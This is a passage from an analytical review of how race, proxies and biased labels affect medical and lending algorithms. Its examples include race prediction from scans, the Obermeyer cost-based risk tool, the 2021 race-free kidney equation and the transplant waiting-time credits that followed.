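### Medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that software could predict a patient's self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally thought nobody could do. The models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

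Gichoya and colleagues looked for an ordinary explanation for how models predicted race from medical images, but did not find one. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body size together gave about 0.65, against more than 0.95 for the images. A ninth of an X-ray was usually enough for nearly the same result, so the signal did not come from one part of the picture. Models still did better than chance on images shrunk to four pixels by four. The researchers wrote that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance", but they saw an enormous risk in it, because doctors who cannot see race in a scan cannot notice when a model is relying on it.

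Later work found that models do not predict race equally well from every kind of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos but were much worse at predicting race. Their race predictions did not transfer well between hospitals and seemed to depend on other known differences between the patient groups.

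Evidence on whether diagnostic models use race is mixed. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises work by Glocker and colleagues on chest X-rays. Models trained to diagnose a single disease contained about as much racial information as a model trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that they learned little or nothing about race in order to diagnose. Earlier research had found that standard X-ray models missed more disease in Black patients, but this gap tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and which diseases the patients had. By contrast, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that its research team's earlier Alzheimer's models used information about sex and race in brain scans. Whether a model uses race may therefore depend on the disease and the kind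 of scan.

Some racial gaps also appear whether or not a model has learned about race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares 299 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. None had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, so they ranked patients about equally well in each group. But most had different false positive rates across racial groups, meaning they wrongly flagged healthy patients more often in one group. This can happen when scores are higher overall in one group, because a shared threshold then flags a larger share of its healthy patients.

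The comparison also varied the encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers. The median gap in false positive rates was 10.2 percentage points for encoders trained on reports that named the patient's race, 9.2 points for those trained on reports without demographic terms, and 9.3 points for an untrained encoder with random settings. Removing demographic terms from the training reports therefore made little difference to the gap. The final classifier might still have picked up race, since even a random encoder passes on some information from the image.

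### Shortcut or shared biology

To test whether a model relies on a trait, researchers often erase the information about that trait from the model and see whether its predictions get worse. Ritvij Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, gives two possible explanations for a drop in accuracy. The model may have used the trait as a shortcut, for example by treating older-looking eyes as diseased. Or ageing and disease may change the eye in similar ways, so that erasing signs of age also erases some signs of disease.

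Sharma's test pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of similar age and the same sex, then erases age and sex again. Within the pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict the disease. Erasing them should therefore not reduce the model's performance if it was using them as a shortcut, but should still reduce it if the biology of the disease overlaps with that of age and sex.

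Sharma ran this test on six general-purpose models for eye photographs and chest X-rays. Erasing age and sex lowered accuracy every time, by as much as 0.09 AUC on one set of eye photographs. After the matching, the loss was always too small to detect, though the set with the 0.09 loss had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age. Sharma concludes that the models had been using shortcuts.

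The study covers age and sex, and its result may not hold for race. But the method would work for race wherever the records include it. It would also show whether the model uses an input because that input is linked to the group, which Yeom and colleagues' definition leaves open.

### Why biased labels make proxies worse

A model that can recognise race does the most damage when its training labels are wrong for one race. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones for members of the disadvantaged group in the training data, then measuring the gap in sensitivity between groups on unaltered test data.

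| Dataset | AUC for guessing race | Gap with original labels | Gap with all the group's favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Employment | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap doubled in the crime data, where the other inputs reveal race almost perfectly, and changed little in the other two datasets. If the inputs don't distinguish the groups, the false labels affect a model's predictions for everyone with similar inputs. If they do, the model learns to predict bad outcomes for members of one group. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the inputs most closely tied to the protected attribute, the false labels widened the gap less. This reduction was large for sex in income data and small for race in the employment data.

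Removing proxies from a model trained on biased labels spreads the error across groups without correcting it. In the employment data, the false labels also reduced sensitivity in the group whose labels were correct, so the gap stayed small partly because the model got worse for everyone.

### Taking proxies out

The simplest remedy is to delete the suspect inputs too. Lenders often do this using what one practitioner called "green and yellow and red lists" of variables, according to research cited in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026). But deleting an input also discards any legitimate information it provides about the outcome. Nirek Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, proposes a test for identifying proxies for race and a way to alter them instead of deleting them.

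Most tests measure how closely an input tracks race on average. That can miss an input that reveals nothing about most people but identifies a few. Nirek Sharma's test divides an input into ranges or categories, finds the one with the highest share of some group, and flags the input if the share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence the lender chooses to require. With B set at 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. A flat 95 percent rule would almost never flag an input that identifies a group as small as the second, because it would require evidence more than 30 times stronger than for the first.

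The second step trains an "adjuster", which uses the person's other inputs to calculate a correction and adds it to the suspect input. The training uses race to find corrections that make the input reveal less about it, but the finished adjuster works without race data. Nirek Sharma tried this on Californian survey data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The method flagged education because people without a high-school diploma disproportionately belonged to the category "some other race".

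| Version of the education input | Highest share of the group in any range | Gain in AUC over leaving education out |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, mild | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, moderate | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, strong | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |

Leaving education out reduced the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The adjusted versions of education kept between 51 and 89 percent of that gain, while adding random noise lost nearly all of it and hid less about race.

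The results are promising for single inputs, but they call for caution. Education counted as a proxy only because Sharma set B at 3. At the stricter value of 19, the threshold would have been about 72 percent, and education would not have counted. The test also examines one input at a time, so it would not detect a combination like the 58 inputs in the crime model, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

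The third reason is that a flexible enough model could learn to recover the original input, because it receives the adjusted input along with the other inputs from which the adjuster calculated the correction. Some of the accuracy that the method keeps may come from this, in which case the model is less blind than the test suggests. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.

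Erasing a trait from inside a model can fail in a similar way. Ritvij Sharma found that a common method, which removes every linear trace of age, left age readable to a small neural network. Further training can also bring a shortcut back more strongly. After he fine-tuned a model on one set of eye photographs, its glaucoma scores tracked age nearly twice as closely in healthy eyes. Its overall accuracy was unchanged, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed this.

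Cook and Kazinnik tried to reduce the loan gaps by weakening the pattern for race inside the language models. When the models had the full profile and the university, the average size of the gap fell from 16.2 to 7.0 basis points for the larger Llama model and from 12.2 to 9.8 for Command R+. Every model still treated the paired applicants differently to some extent. They applied the correction to only one group's applications, so a lender who copied them would need to know, or guess, which applicants belonged to that group.

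### Where little comes back

Other variables sometimes encode race too weakly to matter much. In Yang and Dobbie's bail data, removing these variables' proxy effects changed who was released far less than removing race had. The race-blind breast cancer model greatly underestimated Black women's risk because its other inputs did little to make up for the missing race variable.

In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, Bansal (2025) reports a case in which removing race and sex worked better than more elaborate methods. Bansal simulated loan applicants with incomes, education, credit scores, work histories, ages and postcodes, and built past discrimination into the repayment records.

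| Model | Profit or loss | Racial gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Includes race and sex | −$180,000 | 8.2 points |
| Race and sex removed | −$154,000 | 5.7 points |
| Thresholds set to equalise approval by race | −$450,000 | 0.4 points |
| Thresholds set to equalise sensitivity by race | −$365,000 | 1.8 points |

Removing race and sex lost the least money and narrowed the racial gap, though separate thresholds narrowed it much more. This result makes sense given Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. The simulated records were biased against one group, and it is harder for a model to learn that bias without race as an input.

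The benefit to the disadvantaged group was small in absolute terms. The reported figures imply that its approval rate rose from under 1 percent to about 2 percent, while the other group's was nearly 8 percent. Oddly, a model trained on the true repayment records, without the discrimination, lost $432,000, more than twice as much as the one trained on the biased records. That suggests the approval threshold affected profits at least as much as the choice of inputs did. Bansal warns that real lending data may contain stronger proxies than the simulated data, which included only a few facts about each applicant. A lender that also used purchase histories or written applications would give its model far more possible proxies.

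## Whether the training data record need or past treatment

Removing race narrowed the racial gap in Bansal's simulated loans, where past discrimination had distorted the repayment records. It made predictions worse in the breast cancer study, where the label was advanced cancer, which doctors are unlikely to overlook for long. Much of the difference comes from what race represented in each dataset.

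In a regression, the coefficient on race is the average gap in the recorded outcome between people of different races whose other inputs match. The gap may exist because one group really has the outcome more often, because the records miss more of one group's cases, or because the other inputs are less reliable for one group.

### Equal need, unequal records

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who need a treatment. Doctors recorded all 400 cases in group A but only 300 in group B, whose members see doctors less often. This is an example of label bias, in which the recorded outcome misstates the real one by different amounts in different groups. If a model trained on these records has no other useful inputs, it predicts a need of 40 percent for A and 30 percent for B when it uses race, and 35 percent for everyone when it does not.

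Removing race cuts the shortfall in group B from 10 points to 5 and gives group A a 5-point shortfall too. Both models predict 700 cases among the 2,000 people, when there are really 800.

Even so, removing race can correct the decisions. If a clinic has 1,000 places and fills them by score, they all go to group A under the race-aware model. The race-blind model gives everyone the same score, so the clinic can draw lots and treat the groups equally. If the clinic instead uses a fixed threshold, the result also depends on the size of the scores. With the race-blind model, the clinic treats everybody at a threshold of 32 percent, as in the earlier example of missed diagnoses, but nobody at 38 percent, including the people in group A whom it would have treated with the race-aware model.

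In the table below, group A always has a true need of 40 percent and accurate records, and only group B's values change. An error of −5 means the model's prediction is 5 points too low.

| True need in B | Recorded need in B | Error for B, with race | Error for B, without race | Error for A, without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| 50% | 40% | −10 | −10 | 0 |
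| 50% | 45% | −5 | −7.5 | +2.5 |

The records in the top two rows are identical, but removing race helps group B in one case and only adds errors in the other, so a developer could not tell which case applies from the records alone. When B's true need is 50 percent and its recorded need is 40, the race variable has a coefficient of zero, so removing it leaves a large error unchanged. In the last row, the label is biased against group B, but removing race makes B's shortfall worse because the records still show some of its extra need. Removing race raises the scores of an under-recorded group only if the records make that group look less needy than others.

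Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring the outcome directly, as they did for the old kidney equation by injecting a tracer. More often, the label is something a doctor, insurer or police officer did.

### Admissions from an emergency department

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* uses a doctor's decision, whether to admit a patient, as its label. The researchers developed two neural networks to predict this decision, using records of 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Both networks received what the staff knew when the patient arrived, including age, sex, vital signs, an urgency rating and a short description of the complaint. One also received race.

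The hospital admitted patients after 43.4 percent of visits by white patients, 28.6 percent by Black patients and 25.0 percent by Hispanic patients. The models with and without race had the same overall accuracy, 76.75 percent, and adding race raised the AUC only from 0.838 to 0.839, but their results differed within groups.

| Group | Admissions caught, without race | Admissions caught, with race | Discharges correctly predicted, without race | Discharges correctly predicted, with race |
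|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.7% | 65.4% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| Black | 53.5% | 43.2% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| Hispanic | 48.9% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| Asian | 58.0% | 54.5% | 89.9% | 91.1% |

The test data included 25,073 visits by Black patients. By these percentages, the race-aware model missed about 735 more admissions among them than the race-blind model did, and raised about 775 fewer false alarms. It therefore classified about 40 more visits correctly, and the shift in errors was not visible in overall accuracy, as with the AUC in the breast cancer study.

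The race variable caused the shift. When the researchers randomly shuffled race among the patients before scoring them, the differences between the models almost disappeared.

The researchers read the lower sensitivity as a sign that a race-aware model might underestimate how many Black and Hispanic patients need admission. The data support only the claim that it underestimated how many the hospital admitted. If doctors were sending home Black patients who were as ill as the white patients they admitted, the race-aware model learned to reproduce those decisions, and some of the 775 false alarms it avoided were for patients who needed admission. If Black patients were less ill than their vital signs and complaints suggested, those alarms really were false. The researchers add that insurance, income and the ability to take time off work may affect who stays, and that some patients refuse admission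 or insist on it.

Either reading gives reason for caution, because the 735 extra misses were people whom doctors did admit, presumably after learning information the model didn't have. Data on what happened to the patients who went home would help settle the remaining question. If Black patients in that group died or came back to the hospital more often than white patients with the same score, the admission label would be understating Black patients' need.

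### Spending in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, did have separate evidence of how ill people were. They studied a commercial tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year. The tool they studied did not use race as an input. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most.

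The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

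The tool predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

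The manufacturer had already left race out of the tool, so removing it was not an option. Adding race would probably have changed little, since Black and white patients with the same score already had similar costs. The tool's other inputs, including detailed data on each patient's past spending, were enough to reproduce the difference in treatment.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same records, all without race, that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the riskiest 3 percent.

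| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7 percent. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. Obermeyer and colleagues also report a much larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses how ill each patient turned out to be, which no model knows in advance, so 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

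Doctors did little to correct the tool. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could enrol them, and 19.2 percent of the patients in the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

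Diagnosed chronic conditions are also an imperfect label for need, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the true gap was larger than the study found.

### When a biased label makes an input harmful

Manski advises fixing the label, but developers cannot always do so, and the inputs affect how large the bias is. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when a developer with a biased label should exclude an input.

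Let Y be the real outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the inputs the developer will certainly use, and Z the input in doubt. The fuller model predicts E[Y′ | X, Z], the average recorded outcome among people with the same X and Z, and the simpler one predicts E[Y′ | X]. They proved that

if Cov(E[Y′ | X, Z], Y | X) ≤ 0, then the simpler model's mean squared error on Y is no larger than the fuller model's

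Adding Z gives different scores to people who share the same X. This improves predictions of the real outcome only if the people whose scores rise have that outcome more often. If they have it equally or less often, adding Z makes the predictions worse. In many models the developer only needs to compare signs, and should drop Z if it is associated with a higher recorded outcome but a lower real one, or the reverse.

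Race meets the condition in the example with equal need. Group B has lower recorded need than group A but the same real need, so the covariance is zero. The average squared error is 50 with race (0 for A and 100 for B) and 25 without it. Removing race is always safe when the condition holds, but it can also help when the condition fails. If B's real need were 38 percent and its recorded need 30 percent, the signs would agree and the condition would fail, but removing race would still cut the average squared error from 32 to 17.

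The researchers' main example is neighbourhood as an input to a model that predicts crime from arrests. In an invented case, two people each have three past arrests. Police make arrests for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, so the first person probably committed 6 offences and the second 12. If each person's offending then moves halfway towards an average of 4, the first will commit 5 offences and the second 8, but the first will have more arrests (2.5 against 2). A model that uses neighbourhood will predict the arrests correctly and rank the two people's future offending the wrong way round.

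Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested how often this would matter using 25,918 felony arrests from one large American county. Nobody can observe all offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record, and worse predictions if they offended sufficiently more. The right choice therefore depended on an assumption about crime that could not be checked against the arrest data.

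They also tested the idea on an artificial copy of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, with future cost as the label. One model used 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year and enrolled more Black patients. The experiment removed past spending and demographic details together, so it doesn't show what removing race alone would do.

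Diabetes is probably one of the cases where the label is biased but removing race would do harm. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used an American health survey that gave everyone a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. They trained a model on the doctors' diagnoses, with age, body mass index and race as inputs, and checked it against a label that included the blood test. The model underestimated risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. With the better label, as in Coots and colleagues' diabetes study, only the race-blind model was inaccurate, underestimating risk for the same three groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did not remove race from the model trained on diagnoses. If diagnosed diabetes is also more common in these groups at a given age and weight, removing race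 would have made the underestimates larger, as in the last row of the invented table.

### Inputs that mean less for one group

Obermeyer also co-wrote the strongest argument that race can correct for poor records. In that paper, Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in twelve southern states, most of whom had joined the study through community health centres, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. They identified cases from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys, and their results held up when they defined the outcome in other ways.

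They expected family history to predict colorectal cancer less well for Black participants. Some 7.2 percent of Black participants said they didn't know whether a close relative had had the cancer, compared with 4.4 percent of white participants. Black participants were also less likely to report such a relative (5.9 percent, compared with 8.4 percent of white participants), although they had a slightly higher rate of the cancer themselves.

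A family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among white participants but by 0.98 among Black participants, for whom it had no predictive value. A race-blind model had to use the same multiplier for everyone, which was 1.26. This was too low for white participants with a family history, and it wrongly lowered the estimated risk for Black participants who reported none. The race-aware model used multipliers of 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Among participants who reported no family history, it gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of white participants.

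The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk. They made up 69.1 percent of the study but only 66.1 percent of the people the model placed in the riskier half. Adding race to the model raised that share to 74.4 percent and improved AUC slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613.

Missing reports of family history can explain only a small part of this result. If Black participants had affected relatives as often as white participants did, but some failed to report them, a rough calculation puts the multiplier for those who did report one at about 1.71, not the observed 0.98. The odds for those who reported none would rise by only about 2 percent, not the observed 38 percent. There must also have been many mistaken reports, or some other cause. Zink and colleagues tested different ways of coding the answers and adjusted for income, education and insurance, and the pattern remained. They attribute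 the higher odds to factors including less screening, poorer access to care and environmental exposure.

The study is therefore better evidence that a race-blind model can fail Black patients than of why it does. The race variable probably changed who was in the riskier half mainly by raising every Black participant's score, because fewer than 7 percent of participants reported any family history. Zink and colleagues accept that race adjustments may not help when data are too scarce or the label is biased.

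Some measuring devices are also less reliable for one group. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Any model that uses the reading will rate some seriously ill Black patients as healthy. Both emergency department models received oxygen readings, so a race variable could have corrected for the fault. But the models were trained to predict admission, so the variable reflected the doctors' decisions instead, and those doctors may have relied on the same readings. An oximeter that was equally accurate for Black patients would solve the problem without using race.

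### Race corrections left in old records

A race correction can stay in the data long after a hospital stops using it. The 59-year-old Black man in the kidney example had an estimate of 20.9 in his record, while a non-Black man with the same blood test result had 18.0. If a developer trains a model on those stored estimates and leaves out race, the model will treat the Black man the same as a non-Black man with an estimate of 20.9, whose creatinine was lower.

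A race variable would let the model undo the correction. The multiplier of 1.159 adds 0.148 to the logarithm of every Black patient's estimate, and a regression that uses the logarithm can subtract the same amount through its coefficient on race. Deleting race from such a model therefore makes the correction harder to remove.

The problem gets worse when the model goes into use. After a laboratory changes its equation, the same blood sample produces a different estimate, but the model still processes it as if it came from the old equation. Laboratories switched at different times. According to *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, 30 percent of them used the race-free equation by March 2022, and by late October it accounted for 70 percent of recent reports in one very large records database. Kidney estimates from 2022 therefore come from both equations, and a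 developer needs to know which one produced each estimate.

Developers can recalculate the estimates if the original measurements are still available. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (Oliver, Nee and colleagues, 2024) did this for 1,502,607 adults in the US military's health system, applying both the old and new equations to creatinine results from 2016 to 2019.

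Recalculating kidney estimates without race corrects a model's inputs but not the decisions that doctors based on the old estimates. If the label is the date when a patient joined a transplant list or saw a kidney specialist, the old race multiplier has already affected it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* warns that doctors used race-based kidney estimates to judge heart transplant candidates, and that models trained on data from those years may repeat their judgements. In heart transplantation, the multiplier could have favoured Black patients rather than disadvantaged them, because kidneys that looked healthier than they were would have made these patients seem better candidates.

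In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) consider four ways race correction enters medical AI: corrected inputs, a race variable, proxies, and separate models for each race. They conclude that the obvious remedy for each fails, often because of what the old data contain.

### Labels and inputs together

A single race coefficient can combine errors that have opposite effects on scores. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that B's real need is 6 points higher than A's among people whose records look the same, because B's medical histories are less complete. If doctors also fail to record 10 points of B's need in the outcome data, the race variable will lower B's scores by 4 points relative to A's. Removing it will reduce the shortfall in B's scores from 10 points to 8. If doctors miss only 4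 points, the race variable will raise B's scores by 2 points relative to A's, and removing it will increase the shortfall from 4 points to 5.

The table gives the effect of removing race when the less reliable records belong to the disadvantaged group.

| | Other inputs equally reliable | Other inputs less reliable for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Sound label | Little changes if the other inputs account for the groups' different risks. If they don't, the higher-risk group's scores become too low and the other group's too high, as with breast cancer. | The model reads the weak input in the same way for everyone. Scores for the disadvantaged group become too low if missing information hides its risk, as with colorectal cancer. |
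| Biased label | The disadvantaged group's scores rise if the records make it look less needy, and fall if it still looks needier. Removal moves the error between groups, and a better label reduces it. | Scores can move either way, depending on whether the missing outcomes or the missing information have the larger effect. Developers need to repair both the label and the inputs. |

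## What happened when race was removed from medical tools

Between 2021 and 2023, American medical organisations published race-free versions of four widely used tools: the kidney equation, the caesarean calculator, the reference values for lung function and the equations for heart disease risk. A new formula improves a patient's health only if it moves their score across a threshold, a doctor changes their care as a result, and the new care helps.

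Most studies of these changes only apply the old and new formulas to the same records and count the patients who move to a different category. These projections show whose care could change if doctors follow the thresholds. A few studies instead observed what doctors and hospitals did after a switch, and the best of them are about kidneys.

### The 2021 kidney equation

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all American laboratories adopt a new equation. Its developers had refitted the 2009 formula without the race term. With the same symbols as before, and with α now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, the formula is:

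eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Nearly a third of the original participants were Black, so the new estimates fall between the two old ones. The table again uses the example of the 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, who needs an estimate of 20 or lower to start building up waiting time for a transplant.

| | Old equation, non-Black | Old equation, Black | 2021 equation |
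|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at a creatinine of 3.5 | 18.0 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
| Creatinine at which waiting time begins | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

A Black man of this age now qualifies earlier in his illness than he used to, and a non-Black man qualifies later.

A single formula cannot fit both Black patients and everyone else if their creatinine still differs at the same level of kidney function. *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the new equation underestimated kidney function in Black patients and overestimated it in everyone else. The old equation mostly overestimated it in Black patients. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, covers 23 tests of kidney equations against direct measurement in Black participants. The equations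 underestimated kidney function in nine tests and overestimated it in five. Creatinine equations with a race term tended to overestimate. The largest underestimate, 12.3 points, came from deleting the race multiplier from the 2009 equation without refitting the rest.

European kidney specialists object to the 2021 equation for a different reason. According to *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation*, European laboratories already used the 2009 equation without its race term, and the 2021 equation is less accurate than the 2009 one for non-Black people, who are most of Europe's population. Switching would make estimates less accurate for those patients in order to remove an adjustment that their laboratories did not make.

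An English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), measured kidney function directly in adults with moderate kidney disease. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black participants than in white ones. The researchers found no such gap in any equation that used cystatin C, the blood protein that Cerdeña and colleagues recommend. Removing the Black multipliers from the older equations did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black participants, which adds to the doubt about using an American multiplier in other countries. Results vary with the people studied, and *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* found the new equation more accurate than the old one for both Black and white participants.

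That paper also cites a projection from a national health survey. Under the new equation, 11 percent more Black adults and 20 percent fewer non-Black adults would have a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. The number with more advanced disease would rise 9 percent among Black adults and fall 8 percent among non-Black adults. Because Black adults are a minority, the new equation would remove many more diagnoses than it adds. If the old estimates for non-Black people were roughly right, some of those who lose a diagnosis have the disease. Most of them are probably close to the threshold, though, where a small change in the score matters least.

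Removing the race term could also limit Black patients' access to some diabetes drugs, which doctors prescribe based on estimated kidney function. Powe had credited the term with getting metformin to more Black patients. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* tested this concern on 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones and found that the 2021 equation changed their doses and eligibility very little.

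### Referrals and visits at Stanford

Stanford Health Care switched to the new equation on 1 December 2021. Researchers there used the records of more than half a million adults from January 2019 to September 2023 to check whether more patients saw a kidney specialist after the switch. Stanford HAI reports that Black patients' estimated kidney function fell and many moved to a more severe stage of disease. The quarterly rates of referrals and visits did not change meaningfully.

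National projections help explain why. The NYC Health Department cites an estimate that if laboratories dropped the multiplier from the older equation, another 3.3 million Black Americans would be classified as having stage 3 kidney disease, but only 300,000 more would qualify for referral to a specialist. Stage 3 begins below 60, so a patient whose estimate falls from 62 to 57 gets a diagnosis but is still well above the level at which most doctors refer.

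The study might also have missed a small effect. Only 5 percent of the patients were Black, and many of them presumably had healthy kidneys, so a modest rise in their referrals would be hard to detect. The study also followed patients for less than two years after the switch, and kidney disease usually takes much longer to progress to kidney failure. It is good evidence that lower estimates did not by themselves lead to more specialist referrals at one health system. Earlier diagnosis might still benefit patients later on, or in hospitals where doctors follow the estimate more closely.

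### Returning lost waiting time

Doctors have less discretion in transplantation, because a national rule ties a patient's place in the queue to the kidney estimate. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) runs the US transplant network, OPTN, under a federal contract. According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), OPTN banned race-based estimates on 27 July 2022. The ban helped Black patients whose kidneys were still getting worse, but not those who had already lost waiting time. From 5 January 2023, OPTN required every kidney programme to search its own waiting list for Black candidates whose estimates the old equations had kept above 20, and to request backdated waiting time for them. Programmes had a year to finish.

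The court opinion in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* describes how one patient was credited with waiting time. In September 2011 a laboratory reported Dexter Welch's kidney function as 23 with its equation's race multiplier of 1.21, and 19 without it. His waiting time did not start until he began dialysis in April 2018. In 2023 his hospital found the old result, and the network credited him for the 2,417 days in between. Each day is worth 1/365 of a point, so his priority score rose by 6.62 points. The credit came too late to get him a kidney, because the hospital had made him inactive on the list in October 2022, when he became too ill for a transplant.

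Craig Merritt had been on dialysis for five years when a South Carolina hospital told him, on 3 November 2023, that his credited waiting time for a kidney had doubled. He received a transplant three days later. His case appears in *Is the patient Black?* (Durham, 2025), an investigation that The Markup published in October 2025. Durham also reports that two Philadelphia hospitals adjusted the waiting time of 405 patients, and that 122 of them had transplants sooner as a result. Pooja Singh, who directs kidney medicine at the university that runs the hospitals, says these patients would have received kidneys anyway, perhaps a year or two later. They gained time off dialysis, which matters because patients' health declines the longer they depend on it.

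The main national evidence comes from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026 and summarised in HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had received waiting-time credits. The median credit was 1.7 years, but the mean was about 2.4 years (51,061 years in total), so some candidates must have gained far more than the median.

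The researchers analysed 181,314 candidates, 31 percent of them Black, with an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a policy and looks for a jump when the policy begins. The policy brought a jump of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, whose rate then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. Other candidates' rates fell at the same speed, which suggests that the later decline had little to do with the credits. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* adds that transplants rose among Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and those who joined after.

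The jump came when the policy began, in the group it was meant to help, which is fairly strong evidence that the credits worked. It is not conclusive, because the data begin in January 2022, only a year before the policy, so the projection rests on a short earlier trend. The ban on race-based estimates, which came in the middle of that year, may also have contributed to the rise.

The study mainly measured the effect of the credits, although headlines described the result as a benefit of removing race from the kidney equation. Only candidates whom the network lists as Black or African American can receive a credit. Removing race from the equation changed who would qualify from then on, but the network had to use race to find the people whom the old equation had delayed.

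### Whether other patients waited longer

The order of the waiting list does not change the number of donated kidneys, so moving one person up moves others down. HealthDay reports that the rate for candidates who were not Black rose by 0.6 transplants per 1,000 listings, which was not a significant change. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) quotes an editorial by several doctors who took this as proof that worries about a zero-sum trade were faulty.

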